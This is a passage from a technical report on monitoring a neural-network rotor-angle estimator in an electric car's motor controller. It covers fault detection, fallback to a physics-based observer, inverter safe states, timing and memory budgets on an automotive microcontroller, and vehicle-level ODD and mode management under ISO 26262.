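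| Fault | Sum of phase currents | Torque from power | Speed against wheels | Observer against network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | One sensor: at high current. All sensors: no | No | No | No, both angles stay nearly correct |
| Bias | One sensor: if large. Opposite offsets: no | No | No | Only if the two react differently |
| Gaussian noise | If strong | No | No | If strong |
| Series shift | One phase late: yes. All late: no | Only for long delays | No | No, if both receive the same late samples |
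| Short | One sensor: yes | No | Rarely | Often |
| Omission | One sensor: yes. All sensors: no | If it lasts | If it lasts | Often |
| Constant fault | One sensor: yes, once the motor turns. All sensors: no | If it lasts | If it lasts | Often |
| Hot winding | No | No | No | Only if the observer corrects for temperature |
| Inverter switch stuck open | No | Usually | Only as ripple | Uncertain |
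| Useful speed range | All speeds | Above about 1000 rpm | Above about 1000 rpm | Above about 1000 rpm |

The suggestion by Scholz and colleagues therefore only partly works. The four simple checks can detect gain, bias and delay errors in a single sensor, but none of them detects gain errors or short delays that all sensors share. Detection also depends on where the error enters. Scholz and colleagues added their perturbations after the Clarke transform, where summing the phase currents can no longer detect them.

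NXP describes a safety concept for detecting failures in a traction motor's position signal and uses Matlab simulations to confirm that it works. Developers could test the rules above in the same way, as long as some of the simulated faults affect several sensors at once.

### Errors that both estimates share

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables two supposedly separate safeguards. The network and the observer use different methods, but they read the same currents and voltages. If both receive all four inputs one sample late while the current controllers use fresh currents, both angle estimates lag the rotor by 12° electrical at 5000 rpm. The estimates still agree, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

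A hot winding can have the same effect if both estimates rely on the resistance of a cool one.

Even a small share of errors common to both estimates removes most of the benefit of the second. Suppose each estimate is wrong in 0.1% of samples. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in one sample in a million. If a tenth of the network's errors come from faults that also mislead the observer, both are wrong in about one sample in 10,000, or a hundred times as often. If they share sensors, the network and the observer are also not independent enough to split an ASIL D requirement between them.

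Developers can make the observer and the network more independent without adding a shaft sensor. The observer can adjust its resistance value for winding temperature and check the time stamps of its samples. If the network uses commanded voltages, the observer can use measured ones.

Measured voltages would also help with inverter faults. *Modeling and control of permanent-magnet synchronous generators under open-switch converter faults* (2018) reports measurements from a machine with one inverter switch stuck open, so that the affected phase could no longer carry positive current. The currents $i_d$ and $i_q$ oscillated within a band of 35 amperes, and the speed by roughly 10 radians per second, or about 95 rpm. Such a fault makes the commanded voltages wrong for both estimators, but the phase currents still add up to zero. Replacing the angle estimate would not repair the inverter. In the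 experiment, changes to the current control and the switching pattern greatly reduced the torque ripple and made speed control almost as good as before the fault.

### Switching to the observer

Once a monitor raises a flag, the motor-control unit first has to confirm the alarm, for example by counting flags over 10 ms. Meanwhile, it can keep using the network or extrapolate from the last trusted angle using the wheel speed. Extrapolation works only briefly, because at 5000 rpm a speed error of 0.5% adds 3° of electrical angle error in 5 ms.

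The unit then transfers control to the observer if the observer passes its own checks. An abrupt change of angle would jolt the drivetrain. For example, if the network's angle estimate is 20° off and the field-weakening current is as large as the torque-producing current, the motor delivers either 60% or 128% of the commanded torque, depending on the direction of the error. Correcting the angle has to change the torque, but the unit can make the change gradually.

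One method is to start from the network's angle and reduce the difference to zero over several milliseconds. For a 20° difference and a 10 ms transition, the correction is 0.2° per pass. This method keeps part of the wrong angle in use for longer. A faster method switches the angle immediately but rotates the controllers' stored voltages by the difference $\Delta = \theta_{\text{obs}} - \hat\theta$:

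$$v_d' = v_d\cos\Delta + v_q\sin\Delta, \qquad v_q' = -v_d\sin\Delta + v_q\cos\Delta$$

The voltages at the motor are then the same just before and just after the switch. The current controllers gradually move the actual currents to their targets, and the torque changes with them.

The observer may be accurate enough only at reduced torque and speed. In that case, the unit could halve the maximum torque and limit the hypothetical car to about 70 km/h, where the back-EMF stays below even the lowest supply voltage. It has to lower both limits gradually, because a sudden loss of torque while overtaking is dangerous. The vehicle's mode manager decides how to inform the driver and whether the journey can continue.

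The conditions for returning to the network must be stricter than those for leaving it, or the unit could switch back and forth. For example, it might switch to the observer at a difference of 6° and return only after the difference has stayed below 2° for five seconds. Even these conditions can fail if the torque limit removes the cause of the alarm. If the network fails only with a hot winding at high torque, it will look reliable again as soon as the unit halves the torque. Once the unit switches back, full torque returns and triggers the next alarm. A sensible rule is to allow one return per journey, so that the observer stays in control after a second alarm.

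### Opening the inverter or shorting the motor

If both estimates are unreliable, the unit needs a safe state that does not depend on the rotor position. It can turn off all the inverter switches, which leaves the motor's phases open, or it can create an active short circuit by connecting the phases to each other through the three lower switches.

The choice depends on speed because the back-EMF grows with speed, and the inverter's diodes rectify it even when all switches are off. If the rectified voltage, approximately $\sqrt{3}\,\omega\psi$, exceeds the supply voltage, current flows into the battery and the motor becomes an uncontrolled generator that brakes the car. If the rectified voltage is lower, turning off the inverter may be enough, according to Plexim's worked simulation example, *Motor Drive with Failure Modes*.

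Disconnecting the battery can make the problem worse. Plexim explains that the inverter's capacitor then charges to the rectified back-EMF, which damages the electronics unless the components are oversized. In the invented car, the rectified back-EMF reaches 675 volts at top speed, while the supply voltage is at most 420 volts.

A short circuit avoids this overvoltage, but the current it creates brakes the motor. Once the current has settled, the braking torque is

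$$T_{\text{brake}} = \tfrac{3}{2}\,p\,\psi^2\,\frac{\omega R}{R^2+\omega^2L^2}$$

For the invented car, with the assumed inductance of 0.2 millihenries, this gives the following values:

| Motor speed | Car speed | Rectified back-EMF with open phases | Braking torque with shorted phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 rpm | 1.4 km/h | 6 V | 74 newton-metres |
| 1000 rpm | 12 km/h | 51 V | 17 newton-metres |
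| 5000 rpm | 60 km/h | 254 V | 3.5 newton-metres |
| 10,000 rpm | 121 km/h | 508 V | 1.8 newton-metres |
| 13,300 rpm | 160 km/h | 675 V | 1.3 newton-metres |

Open phases are better at low speed because they let the car roll freely, while shorted phases are better at high speed because they prevent the overvoltage and hardly brake the car. The rectified back-EMF reaches the supply voltage at about 5900 rpm (71 km/h) when the battery is nearly empty and about 8300 rpm (100 km/h) when it is full. A designer would choose a changeover speed below 5900 rpm.

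The wheel sensors should supply the speed for this decision because the network's angle may be the faulty signal. In the General Motors patent *Fault shutdown control of an electric machine in a vehicle*, by Berry, Wang and colleagues, the controller also checks voltage. It changes from shorted to open phases only when both the calculated back-EMF and the voltage rise on the battery side are below calibrated limits.

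The table leaves out the first moments of a short circuit, when the current can rise far above its final value and permanently weaken the magnets. Olson and colleagues, in *Active Short-Circuit Strategy for PMSMs*, point out weaknesses in earlier methods of limiting this peak. One assumes that the motor carries no load when the short circuit begins, which is optimistic for a fault during hard acceleration. Another alternates between open and shorted phases but becomes less effective at lower speeds.

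*Suppression of Current Fluctuations and the Brake Torque for PMSM Shutoff* proposes a gradual transition, in which the inverter splits each switching period between open and shorted phases and gradually reduces the open part to zero. In *Enhanced Active Short Circuit Technique for Fault Management in Electric Vehicle Powertrains*, Saadat, Tailor and colleagues (2025) regulate the phase currents and stabilise the supply voltage during the transition, and report significantly lower current peaks. In *A smarter approach to protecting electric vehicles*, the supplier SEG Automotive makes a similar claim for its own product, which first holds the voltage of an 800-volt system between 920 and 950 volts. Some of these methods depend on measured phase currents, so developers have to check that they still work when a faulty current sensor caused the alarm.

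### Evidence from other monitored controllers

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) tested a switching system on a pendulum and a small rover. In a Simplex architecture, an untrusted but capable controller normally runs the machine. A monitor switches control to a simpler, safer controller when the machine approaches a dangerous state.

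In the first experiment, a neural network with 769 adjustable values balanced a pendulum upright, giving a new command every 4 ms. The monitor combined the two measured angles and their speeds in a vector $x$ and calculated the index $x^\top P x$. The researchers chose the matrix $P$ so that the safe controller could recover the pendulum from any state with an index below 1. The safe controller took over when the index reached 1, and the network resumed control only when the index fell below 0.1, which corresponds to a state about a third of the way from perfect balance to the limit. After a strong push, the network drove the pendulum towards instability. The monitor switched to the safe controller in time to restore balance, and the network then resumed control.

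Nesti and colleagues checked the limit in simulation by sampling states along it and varying the pendulum's parameters by 5%. The safe controller could recover from all the sampled states, although they note that sampling cannot guarantee recovery from every state. They also say that the monitor should predict the next state, since one bad command could push the pendulum into a state from which the safe controller cannot recover. They left this out because computing time was short and their limit was cautious.

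The rover drove through a corridor about 20 metres long. Its monitor used laser distance measurements to define three zones around obstacles. The monitor limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone, and stopped it in the inner zone. After a stop, a person had to approve the restart. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms cycle. In another test, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The rover swerved more, but the monitor limited its speed, and it reached the end of the corridor without stopping.

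These experiments show that switching can work on real machines, but the results come from individual runs and include no failure rates. Three of the seven authors have ties to Accelerat, which makes the software that isolates the two controllers from each other.

The timing measured on the pendulum does not carry over to the motor. Over 10,000 samples, the round trip through the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms. The slowest sample was just under the 4 ms deadline, and even the fastest took longer than the motor's 0.1 ms control pass.

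A more important difference is that both monitors had trustworthy measurements of the state they were protecting, from angle encoders on the pendulum and a laser scanner on the rover. The car has no shaft sensor, so its monitor may not detect a dangerous state.

*Predictive Safeguarding and Performance Monitoring for Learning-based Vehicle Motion Controllers* (Ahmic, Ultsch and colleagues, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), addresses a function closer to the car. It covers controllers that learn from rewards, a method called reinforcement learning, to control the vehicle's motion. These controllers are still one level above the motor's angle estimate.

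Bosch's *Virtual Redundancy* (2026), an industrial proposal, is much closer to the motor case. It replaces backup sensors with AI estimates and uses an independent monitor to check for OOD inputs and uncertainty. If an input is too far out of distribution or the uncertainty is too high, control passes to a physics-based estimator or a reduced operating mode. Bosch claims up to 30% lower costs for safety hardware. The proposal shows that a major supplier considers the architecture attractive, but it provides no test data to show how well the architecture performs.

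### Whether a good fallback makes the network unnecessary

One objection is that if the observer is good enough to take over from the network, a carmaker could use the observer all the time. This objection is stronger for a motor than for most uses of AI. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to use machine learning in a safety-critical function: nobody can program the function by hand, and a learned model performs well on new data. Only the second reason applies here, because engineers have long known how to program a rotor-position estimator.

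Supporters of the network can reply that a fallback needs to be safe only for a short time or at reduced performance. For example, a rover can stop safely as a fallback, but it has to move to be useful. Similarly, an observer might be accurate enough at half torque but fail at full torque, where magnetic saturation changes the inductance. The network would then let the motor run above half torque.

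However, a fault can occur at full torque and high speed, so the observer has to stay accurate enough under those conditions until the torque has been safely reduced. A larger error may be acceptable for a few tens of milliseconds, but developers have to show this for the worst operating points. If the observer is not accurate enough, the unit has to open or short the phases directly, and the car loses its drive.

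The case for the network therefore depends on how it compares with a well-tuned observer on the same motor, and that comparison is missing. If the observer meets the tolerance at every speed and load where the network operates, the network adds cost and new failure modes for little benefit. If the network allows noticeably more torque, higher efficiency or a lower takeover speed, the added complexity may be worthwhile.

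### The cost of switching needlessly

A false alarm does little harm if the observer takes over smoothly and the driver does not need full torque. A needless shutdown leaves the car without drive, a hazard that published analyses rate from ASIL A to ASIL D. Even a low rate of needless shutdowns is serious in a large fleet. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year and shut down needlessly once every 100,000 hours, 4,000 cars a year lose drive with no fault present.

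Designers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but this reduces safety. Nesti and colleagues, for example, kept the rover's side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in the corridor, which was only about two metres wide. They considered the small zones acceptable because the network's normal top speed was 1 m/s.

A fixed fallback can also be more restrictive than the situation requires. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) criticise such fallbacks in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* for ignoring how different safe actions affect later performance. Their method compares actions using safe simulations. The motor-control unit could make a simpler choice among keeping full torque with the observer, reducing torque and shutting down.

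The unit's reaction should match the strength of the evidence. If there is only an OOD alarm, the unit could switch from the network's angle estimate to the observer's without limiting the torque, as long as the observer is reliable at the current operating point. If the network and the observer disagree, the unit could reduce the torque while it checks both against the wheel speed. It would shut down the drive only if both estimates fail their checks or the calculated torque is dangerously wrong. The OOD alarm can then be sensitive because false alarms at this stage barely affect the driver, while the shutdown needs a far lower false-alarm rate.

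## Running the network and its monitors on an automotive microcontroller

The network, its monitors and the observer must all run on a small chip inside the inverter and finish within one pass of the control loop. Developers train the network on a desktop computer, then convert it into code for that chip. The conversion slightly changes the network's outputs, so it needs its own error limit.

### From a trained network to code

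Scholz and colleagues describe four conversion steps. Import translates the trained model from a framework such as TensorFlow into the conversion tool's own format, which may simplify the network's structure. Quantisation replaces floating-point numbers with fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary digits after the point. Optimisation removes parts that have no effect after training, such as layers that multiply by 1. Code generation turns the result into a program, typically using function libraries for the particular chip.

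The errors from these steps must together stay within 1°:

$$E_{\text{import}} + E_{\text{quantisation}} + E_{\text{optimisation}} + E_{\text{code}} \le 1^\circ$$

Scholz and colleagues assume that code generation works correctly, so they do not examine the last term. Qualified tools make this assumption safer. In *SmartCode Product Matrix* (2024), the compiler maker TASKING lists libraries for the chip's accelerator that it has qualified up to ASIL D. Developers can also test the generated code directly. MathWorks' example uses processor-in-the-loop testing, in which a desktop computer sends inputs to the code on the real chip and reads back the outputs. *Model-Based Design and Virtual ECUs targeting the PPU* (Thiel, 2025) presents the same kind of test on a software model of the chip, into which engineers can also inject errors.

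If the conversion adds its full 1° of error, only 2° of the ±3° target tolerance remains for errors from the network itself and from disturbed inputs. Scholz and colleagues do not say whether they ran their robustness tests before or after conversion. If they ran them before, an estimate that was 2.5° off would have passed, but the conversion could then push it past 3°.

### Checking the error limits

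Scholz and colleagues translate the 1° limit into limits of about 0.017 on the vector error and 0.005 on the mean squared error of the sine and cosine outputs. The vector error limit is correct, because turning a vector of length 1 by 1° moves its tip by $2\sin(0.5^\circ) = 0.0175$.

The second limit is too loose. If the errors are equally large in all directions, the typical angle error in radians is the square root of the mean squared error. A limit of 0.005 therefore gives 0.071 radians, or about 4°, which is more than the 3° allowed for the whole estimate. A limit of about 0.0003 would match 1°.

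The measured errors meet both limits easily. The converted network used between 9 and 14 binary digits after the point, and the comparison with the original gave these results (the angles are own calculations):

| Measure | Stated limit | Limit as an angle | Measured | Measured value as an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the outputs | 0.017 | 1° | Over 95% within ±0.005 | At most 0.4° for those within the range |
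| Mean squared error | 0.005 | About 4° | 0.0000029 | About 0.1° |

Neither result gives the largest error, although the 1° rule sets a limit for it. The mean squared error implies that at most about 2% of the samples were off by 1° or more, because a larger share would by itself have raised the average above the measured value (own calculation, assuming that the average covers both outputs). The true share is probably much smaller, but developers should still report the largest error.

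### Conversion errors outside nominal conditions

The test covered only nominal conditions, and Scholz and colleagues recommend reserving a further margin for noise, gain shifts and conditions outside the model. Rounding alone can use up much of the 1° at low speed, which an average over all speeds would hide. Suppose the invented car's software scales its voltages so that 242 volts equals 1 and stores them with nine digits after the binary point, so each voltage can be off by up to 0.24 volts. At 5000 rpm, an error this large in one voltage shifts the angle by less than 0.1°. At 1000 rpm, where the back-EMF is only 29 volts, it shifts the angle by almost 0.5°. With 14 digits, the shift at 1000 rpm is below 0.02° (own calculations for an estimator that solves the motor equations).

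Using more bits after the binary point leaves fewer before it, which reduces the range of values a number can represent. A 16-bit number with 14 bits after the point can represent values from −2 to just under 2. If a sensor error raises a value inside the network from 1.95 to 2.05, the stored number can wrap around to −1.95 unless the software caps it. The original network's output would barely change, but the converted network could return a very different angle. Developers therefore have to repeat the perturbation tests on the converted network.

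They also have to repeat them in closed loop if the network uses its own previous outputs as inputs, as in MathWorks' autoregressive example, because comparing the two versions on identical recorded inputs would not show whether rounding errors accumulate from one pass to the next.

The monitors go through a similar conversion. An error of 0.005 in each output changes the sum of their squares by at most about 0.014, so the illustrative threshold of 0.05 still works (own calculation). A Mahalanobis detector is more sensitive to the conversion because its inverse covariance matrix can contain very large and very small numbers. Developers should choose its alarm threshold using scores from the converted detector.

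### The AURIX TC4x and its accelerator

Scholz and colleagues use Infineon's AURIX TC4x as their example target hardware. This family of car microcontrollers has up to six general-purpose TriCore processor cores that run at up to 500 MHz. It also has a parallel processing unit (PPU), an accelerator that applies one instruction to many numbers at once. According to Infineon, the PPU combines an ordinary 32-bit core with a vector unit for 8-, 16- or 32-bit numbers.

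The width of the vector unit determines how many numbers it can process together. Infineon lists widths of 128, 256 and 512 bits. The software company emmtrix reports in its wiki article *Infineon AURIX TC4x Parallel Processing Unit (PPU)* that only certain pre-production chips had the 512-bit version. A 128-bit vector unit handles eight 16-bit numbers at once. A network layer with 28 units then needs four groups, the last half empty, so a layer with 32 units would take about as long.

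MathWorks runs the conventional motor control on one TriCore core and the network on the PPU, a division that also suits monitoring. The TriCore core sends the voltages and currents to the PPU and receives the estimated sine and cosine in return.

### A time budget for one pass

None of the published examples gives an execution time for the network on this chip, so the following budget is estimated from the known size of Infineon's earlier network, 3,976 multiply-accumulate operations. It assumes four clock cycles per multiplication on a 500 MHz TriCore core. For the PPU, it assumes a 128-bit vector unit at 400 MHz that reaches a quarter of its peak rate.

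| Step | Runs on | Basis | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the currents | Analogue-to-digital converter | Assumed | 2 µs |
| Clarke transform, scaling, checks on the inputs | TriCore core 0 | 250 cycles, assumed | 0.5 µs |
| Send the inputs to the PPU | TriCore core 0 and PPU | Assumed | 2 µs |
| Run the network | PPU | 3,976 operations | 5 µs |
| Return the sine and cosine | TriCore core 0 and PPU | Assumed | 2 µs |
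| Mahalanobis detector for seven samples | TriCore core 1 | 812 multiplications | 6.5 µs, in parallel |
| Observer | TriCore core 1 | 500 cycles, assumed | 1 µs, in parallel |
| Check the outputs and choose an angle | TriCore core 0 | 250 cycles, assumed | 0.5 µs |
| Park transforms, current control, new inverter commands | TriCore core 0 | 1,000 cycles, assumed | 2 µs |

The detector and the observer finish while core 0 waits for the PPU, so the pass takes about 14 µs of the available 100 µs. An ensemble of five networks would raise the total to about 34 µs. Without the PPU, a single TriCore core could do all the work in about 44 µs (own calculations). A network this small therefore does not need an accelerator at 10 kHz, although using one leaves more time for other functions.

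The budget describes an undisturbed pass, but a safety case must use the longest possible execution time. The network's computing time is predictable because it performs practically the same operations for every input. Delays from shared memory access and competition for the PPU are less predictable. *Heterogeneous computing to enable highest level of safety* (Venkatadri, 2021), an Infineon presentation that predates series production, describes a PPU that several processor cores share. The PPU's software does not distinguish between the cores that send it work, and the design provides only one level of interruption. If another function occupied the PPU for 200 µs, the motor controller would miss two position estimates. The position network therefore needs either priority or exclusive use of the PPU. Developers can reduce memory delays by keeping the weights in the PPU's own memory, as MathWorks'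 *Getting Started with PPU Accelerator for Infineon AURIX TC4x Microcontrollers* demonstrates.

The control loop also needs a rule for late results. For example, it could wait until 40 µs after sampling, then extrapolate from the last trusted angle and count the missing estimate as a flag. It must also recognise an old result left in shared memory. The check on the change between samples detects a repeated angle at top speed, where it is 32° behind, but not at 1000 rpm, where it is only 2.4° behind. A counter detects old results at every speed. The TriCore core attaches a new number to each set of inputs, the PPU returns it with the result, and the TriCore core rejects any result with the wrong number.

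### Memory and computing time for the detectors

The following estimates for the four OOD detectors on one TriCore core use the same assumptions, with 32-bit numbers, 50 cycles per exponential and 20 cycles per table lookup (own calculations).

| Detector | Memory, current sample / seven samples | Time per score, current sample / seven samples |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 56 bytes / 1.7 KB | 0.2 µs / 6.5 µs |
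| Diagonal distance (variances only) | 32 bytes / 0.2 KB | 0.1 µs / 0.4 µs |
| KDE with 1,000 stored samples | 16 KB / 112 KB | 132 µs / 324 µs |
| HBOS with 50 bins per input | 0.8 KB / 5.6 KB | 0.2 µs / 1.3 µs |

Infineon's network needs about 8 KB, assuming 16-bit weights and the layer sizes inferred earlier. KDE needs up to 14 times as much memory and cannot finish within one pass on a TriCore core. Venkatadri gives the PPU's vector memory as 32 to 128 KB, depending on the chip, so the larger KDE detector would either fill most of it or not fit.

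However, the detector does not have to score every sample. If the larger KDE detector ran once per millisecond on a separate core, it would occupy about a third of that core and still produce ten scores in 10 ms. This may be worthwhile because KDE detected bias better than the Mahalanobis distance. Developers would have to recalculate the alarm rule for fewer scores.

### Keeping the monitor independent

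A monitor cannot detect a fault in the network if the same fault disables the monitor. For example, a programming error could make the network's code write past the end of its output buffer and overwrite the monitor's alarm threshold with a huge number. The network would then return wrong angles without the monitor raising an alarm.

Memory protection prevents this, because the hardware blocks any write outside the area assigned to a program. Running the two programs on separate cores is not enough if both cores can write to the same memory. Venkatadri lists such protection for the TC4x's cores and peripherals, and for the circuits that copy data without using a core. The two programs need to share only the buffers for exchanging inputs and results. ISO 26262's term for this separation is freedom from interference.

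Lockstep detects hardware faults, such as a bit changed by radiation or a defect in one processor core. A second core executes the same instructions as the main one, and a circuit compares the results and raises an alarm if they differ. Infineon describes the TC4x's TriCore cores as fully lockstepped, which makes them a good place to run the monitor and the observer. Lockstep cannot detect a programming error or a poorly trained network, because both cores would compute the same wrong result.

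The fallback should also be separate from the PPU. MathWorks' *Analyze Sensorless Observers for Field-Oriented Control Using Multiple Cores of Infineon AURIX* runs three types of physics-based observer on a second TriCore core without affecting the motor control on the main one. An observer on that core can continue if the PPU fails, but its estimate and the network's would still depend on the same current sensors.

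### Reacting when a program stops

A program that hangs cannot report its own failure. A watchdog detects the hang using a timer that the program must reset regularly. If a reset doesn't arrive in time, the watchdog triggers an alarm. A monitor can still reset the watchdog while skipping its checks, so it should do so only after completing every step.

Infineon's *Safety and security alarm management unit* (2024) describes a separate unit in the TC4x that collects hardware alarms. Developers choose a reaction for each alarm, such as interrupting the processor cores, resetting only the PPU, or signalling a fault to another chip. In motor control, the reaction to a PPU fault could be to reset only the PPU while the observer supplies the angle.

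Infineon also gives an example in which the reaction to an alarm fails. A safety mechanism raises the alarm, and the unit interrupts the processor core and starts a recovery timer, but the core hangs and does not stop the timer. When the timer runs out, the unit signals a fault on an output pin, and an external chip resets the microcontroller.

The alarm unit has two physically isolated parts with independent clocks and power supplies. One part handles the alarms, and the other monitors it and can signal a fault by itself. The second part also receives alarms about clock, power and temperature problems, because these could disable the first part before it reacts.

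A full reset leaves the motor without a controller, so the inverter needs a safe state that does not depend on the microcontroller. The alarm unit can set selected pins to a fixed state, but whether the phases should be open or shorted depends on the motor's speed. A separate circuit would have to make that choice, for example by measuring the voltage on the battery side of the inverter.

### Testing the monitor with a known bad input

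A monitor may raise no flags for years because nothing goes wrong or because it no longer works. A self-test can tell which by running the detector on a stored input that must trigger a flag. The test also needs a stored input that must not trigger one.

In the earlier circle example, normal currents have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2, currents that are 50% too large have one of 4.5, and the threshold is 3. If a fault raises the threshold to 300, the detector accepts the oversized currents and fails the test. If a fault lowers it to 1, the detector flags both inputs, so only the test with normal currents reveals the fault.

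The test should use the same code and stored values as normal monitoring, but its result must not reach the alarm counter. Running it every 10 ms would use less than 0.2% of a core's time, even with two inputs, and would normally find a failed detector well within Infineon's 60 ms interval (own calculation). Testing the switch to the observer is harder. The observer does not work at standstill, so a test before departure can check only the switching logic.

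Developers can test the network in a similar way by storing an input with its exact output, which the fixed-point version should reproduce bit for bit. A single input can miss damaged weights, because many units may return zero for it, and damage to the weights connected to those units may not change the output. A checksum over the stored weights covers all of them.

Infineon's *Safe application development for AURIX™ Application Kit TC3xx Safety* (2024) provides example code that injects faults and triggers alarms on the previous chip family. The code tests the chip's own safety mechanisms, so the developers of the position sensor have to add tests for the OOD detector and the other checks on the network.

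### What the chip's ASIL D rating covers

Infineon's *Microcontroller Safety Products PRO-SIL™/ ISO26262* states that the company developed AURIX as a safety element out of context for applications up to ASIL D. The rating covers the chip's development and its handling of hardware faults. Infineon also claims that the alarm unit and the chip's safety mechanisms detect and report more than 99% of the microcontroller's critical failure modes in time. These failure modes do not include wrong predictions by the network. If the network has learned to return 60° when the rotor is at 40°, a chip that is working correctly will still calculate 60°.

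For an ASIL D safety goal, ISO 26262 suggests a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million operating hours. The robustness criterion for the network allows 5% of estimates to miss the tolerance, which at 10 kHz is 1.8 million estimates an hour (own calculation). The two figures are not directly comparable, because a single bad estimate is not a dangerous failure. However, the hardware failure rate provides no evidence about how often the network's estimates miss the tolerance.

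Some descriptions blur this distinction. The announcement in Power Systems Design calls the PPU an "ASIL-D compliant AI-accelerator". It also cites Fraunhofer IKS's assessment of the chip family, but the assessment framework covers robustness, data and the operational design domain, which depend on the trained model and its use. The announcement says that the chip provides mechanisms for compliance at the application level, so the carmaker still has to assess each network. The emmtrix article argues that the PPU makes a network's execution "deterministic and monitorable enough" for an ASIL D system. Deterministic execution makes errors repeatable, which helps with testing, but does not make them less frequent.

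The standards do not provide a simple way to derive an ASIL from a network's accuracy either. CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company, notes that ISO/PAS 8800 does not define how AI systems should achieve an ASIL and that ISO 26262 lacks specific guidance for machine learning. To address this, two CARIAD specialists propose testing properties such as robustness after data preparation, training and deployment, where more effective test methods would support a higher ASIL. Development teams at Volkswagen already use the concept, but it remains a company proposal.

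A carmaker can instead assign the ASIL D requirement to a conventional monitor and a safe state, both on lockstepped cores, and give the network a lower rating. The monitor then has to catch every dangerous angle error in time. The chip's documentation can show that the monitor's code runs reliably, but not how many of those errors the monitor misses.

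## Monitoring at vehicle level and revising the limits after release

The motor-control unit can replace a bad angle estimate or shut the motor down within milliseconds, but it has no information about whether the car is parking or overtaking a lorry. Vehicle-level functions combine the unit's alarms with the driving conditions and set the limits within which the car may continue. After release, the carmaker has to check whether those limits still suit the cars on the road.

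### The ODD handler and the mode manager

Scholz and colleagues name two such functions, the ODD Handler Unit and the Automated System Mode Manager. Together they keep the vehicle within its validated limits and coordinate the change to a safe mode when conditions fall outside those limits. The white paper does not specify their inputs, outputs or order of authority. The table shows one possible design for the invented car from the earlier sections.

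| | ODD handler | Mode manager |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Checks whether current conditions are within the validated limits | Chooses the car's response |
| Inputs | Wheel speed, winding temperature, supply voltage, sensor faults, estimator in use | Result from the ODD handler, torque available from the motor-control unit, pedals, vehicle speed |
| Outputs | "Inside", "near the limit", "outside" or "unknown", plus the limits that apply now | Torque and speed limits, how fast they change, message to the driver, permission to restart |
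| Reaction time | About 100 ms | 100 ms to several seconds |

Shakeri defines ODD monitoring as checking whether the conditions that a vehicle's sensors measure satisfy the ODD specification, and notes that measurement methods remain largely unstandardised. The handler needs an "unknown" result because a sensor can fail. Without a winding temperature reading, for example, it cannot confirm that the winding is within the 150 °C limit and should treat it as hot.

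The mode manager comes from automated driving and is included in the technical report ISO/TR 4804 (ISO, 2020). According to Lanyi's presentation on an automated traffic-jam pilot, it checks the conditions for switching the function on and off, and ensures that the car has reached a fail-safe state or that the driver has safely taken over. For the motor, the fallback is another estimator or a safe state instead of the driver.

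The motor-control unit must be able to act without authorization from either function. In *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) point out that tactical decisions can take seconds, while a vehicle must compensate for critical errors much faster. They want automated vehicles to be capable of both responses, and suggest that the fast response may need a redundant fallback layer.

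For less urgent problems, a simple rule settles the order of authority. Each function can lower the torque limit, but none can raise a limit that another has set:

$$T_{\text{allowed}} = \min\left(T_{\text{unit}},\; T_{\text{ODD}},\; T_{\text{mode}}\right)$$

If the unit allows 105 newton-metres, the handler 80 and the mode manager 210, the motor may deliver at most 80, whether it is driving or braking the car. The mode manager controls how quickly the limit falls, unless the unit detects immediate danger.

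### Narrowing the domain when a part degrades

A car with a degraded part can sometimes keep driving. Colwell's 2018 thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposed changing the ODD while the vehicle drives, according to what its remaining parts can do. In a paper the same year, Colwell and four co-authors called the result a restricted operational domain. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes that paper's example, in which a sensor failure shortens the distance at which an automated vehicle can detect objects, but the vehicle can keep driving under a smaller set of conditions.

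As Nolte and colleagues describe the architecture, health monitors report the state of each part to a manager, which works out the current restrictions. A separate monitor checks whether the vehicle is within those restrictions, and a supervisor selects the operating mode. In the motor example, the ODD handler would do the work of the manager and the separate monitor, and the mode manager would act as the supervisor. Colwell implemented the approach as a proof of concept, but Nolte and colleagues note that the paper left it to future work to use the monitoring results in the driving software itself.

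If $C$ is the full ODD and $R_i$ is the set of conditions that remains safe with fault $i$, the restricted domain for several independent faults is

$$C_{\text{restricted}} = C \cap R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots$$

Faults that affect each other need their own entry. For example, a car may be able to drive without the network or without the observer, but not without both. The following entries are illustrative:

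| Degraded part | What the car loses | Restricted domain |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Its normal angle estimate | 105 newton-metres and 70 km/h, using the observer |
| Observer | The fallback for the network | 70 km/h, so that the unit can safely open the phases if the network also fails |
| Winding temperature sensor | Evidence that the winding is below 150 °C | A torque that cannot overheat the winding, such as 80 newton-metres |
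| Network and observer | Any reliable angle | None, so the unit opens or shorts the phases |

Half torque still provides about 3,300 newtons at the wheels, enough to drive a 1,800 kg car up a 15% slope (own calculation). A complete shutdown would leave the car without drive on that slope.

The observer entry follows an idea from Brettin and colleagues' work on cars driven remotely by a person. They limit such a car's ODD to conditions in which a dedicated onboard system could stop it with minimal risk if the connection failed. Similarly, the motor controller should use the network only where a fallback is available. Driving at 160 km/h, for example, requires a fallback even when the network is working correctly.

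Stopping also carries risk. In earlier simulations by several of the same researchers, a remotely driven car lost its connection and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it, which could be considered unsafe under their assumptions. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions for different degradations. For the electric car, this might mean continuing at reduced torque, driving only to the next parking area, or rolling to a stop.

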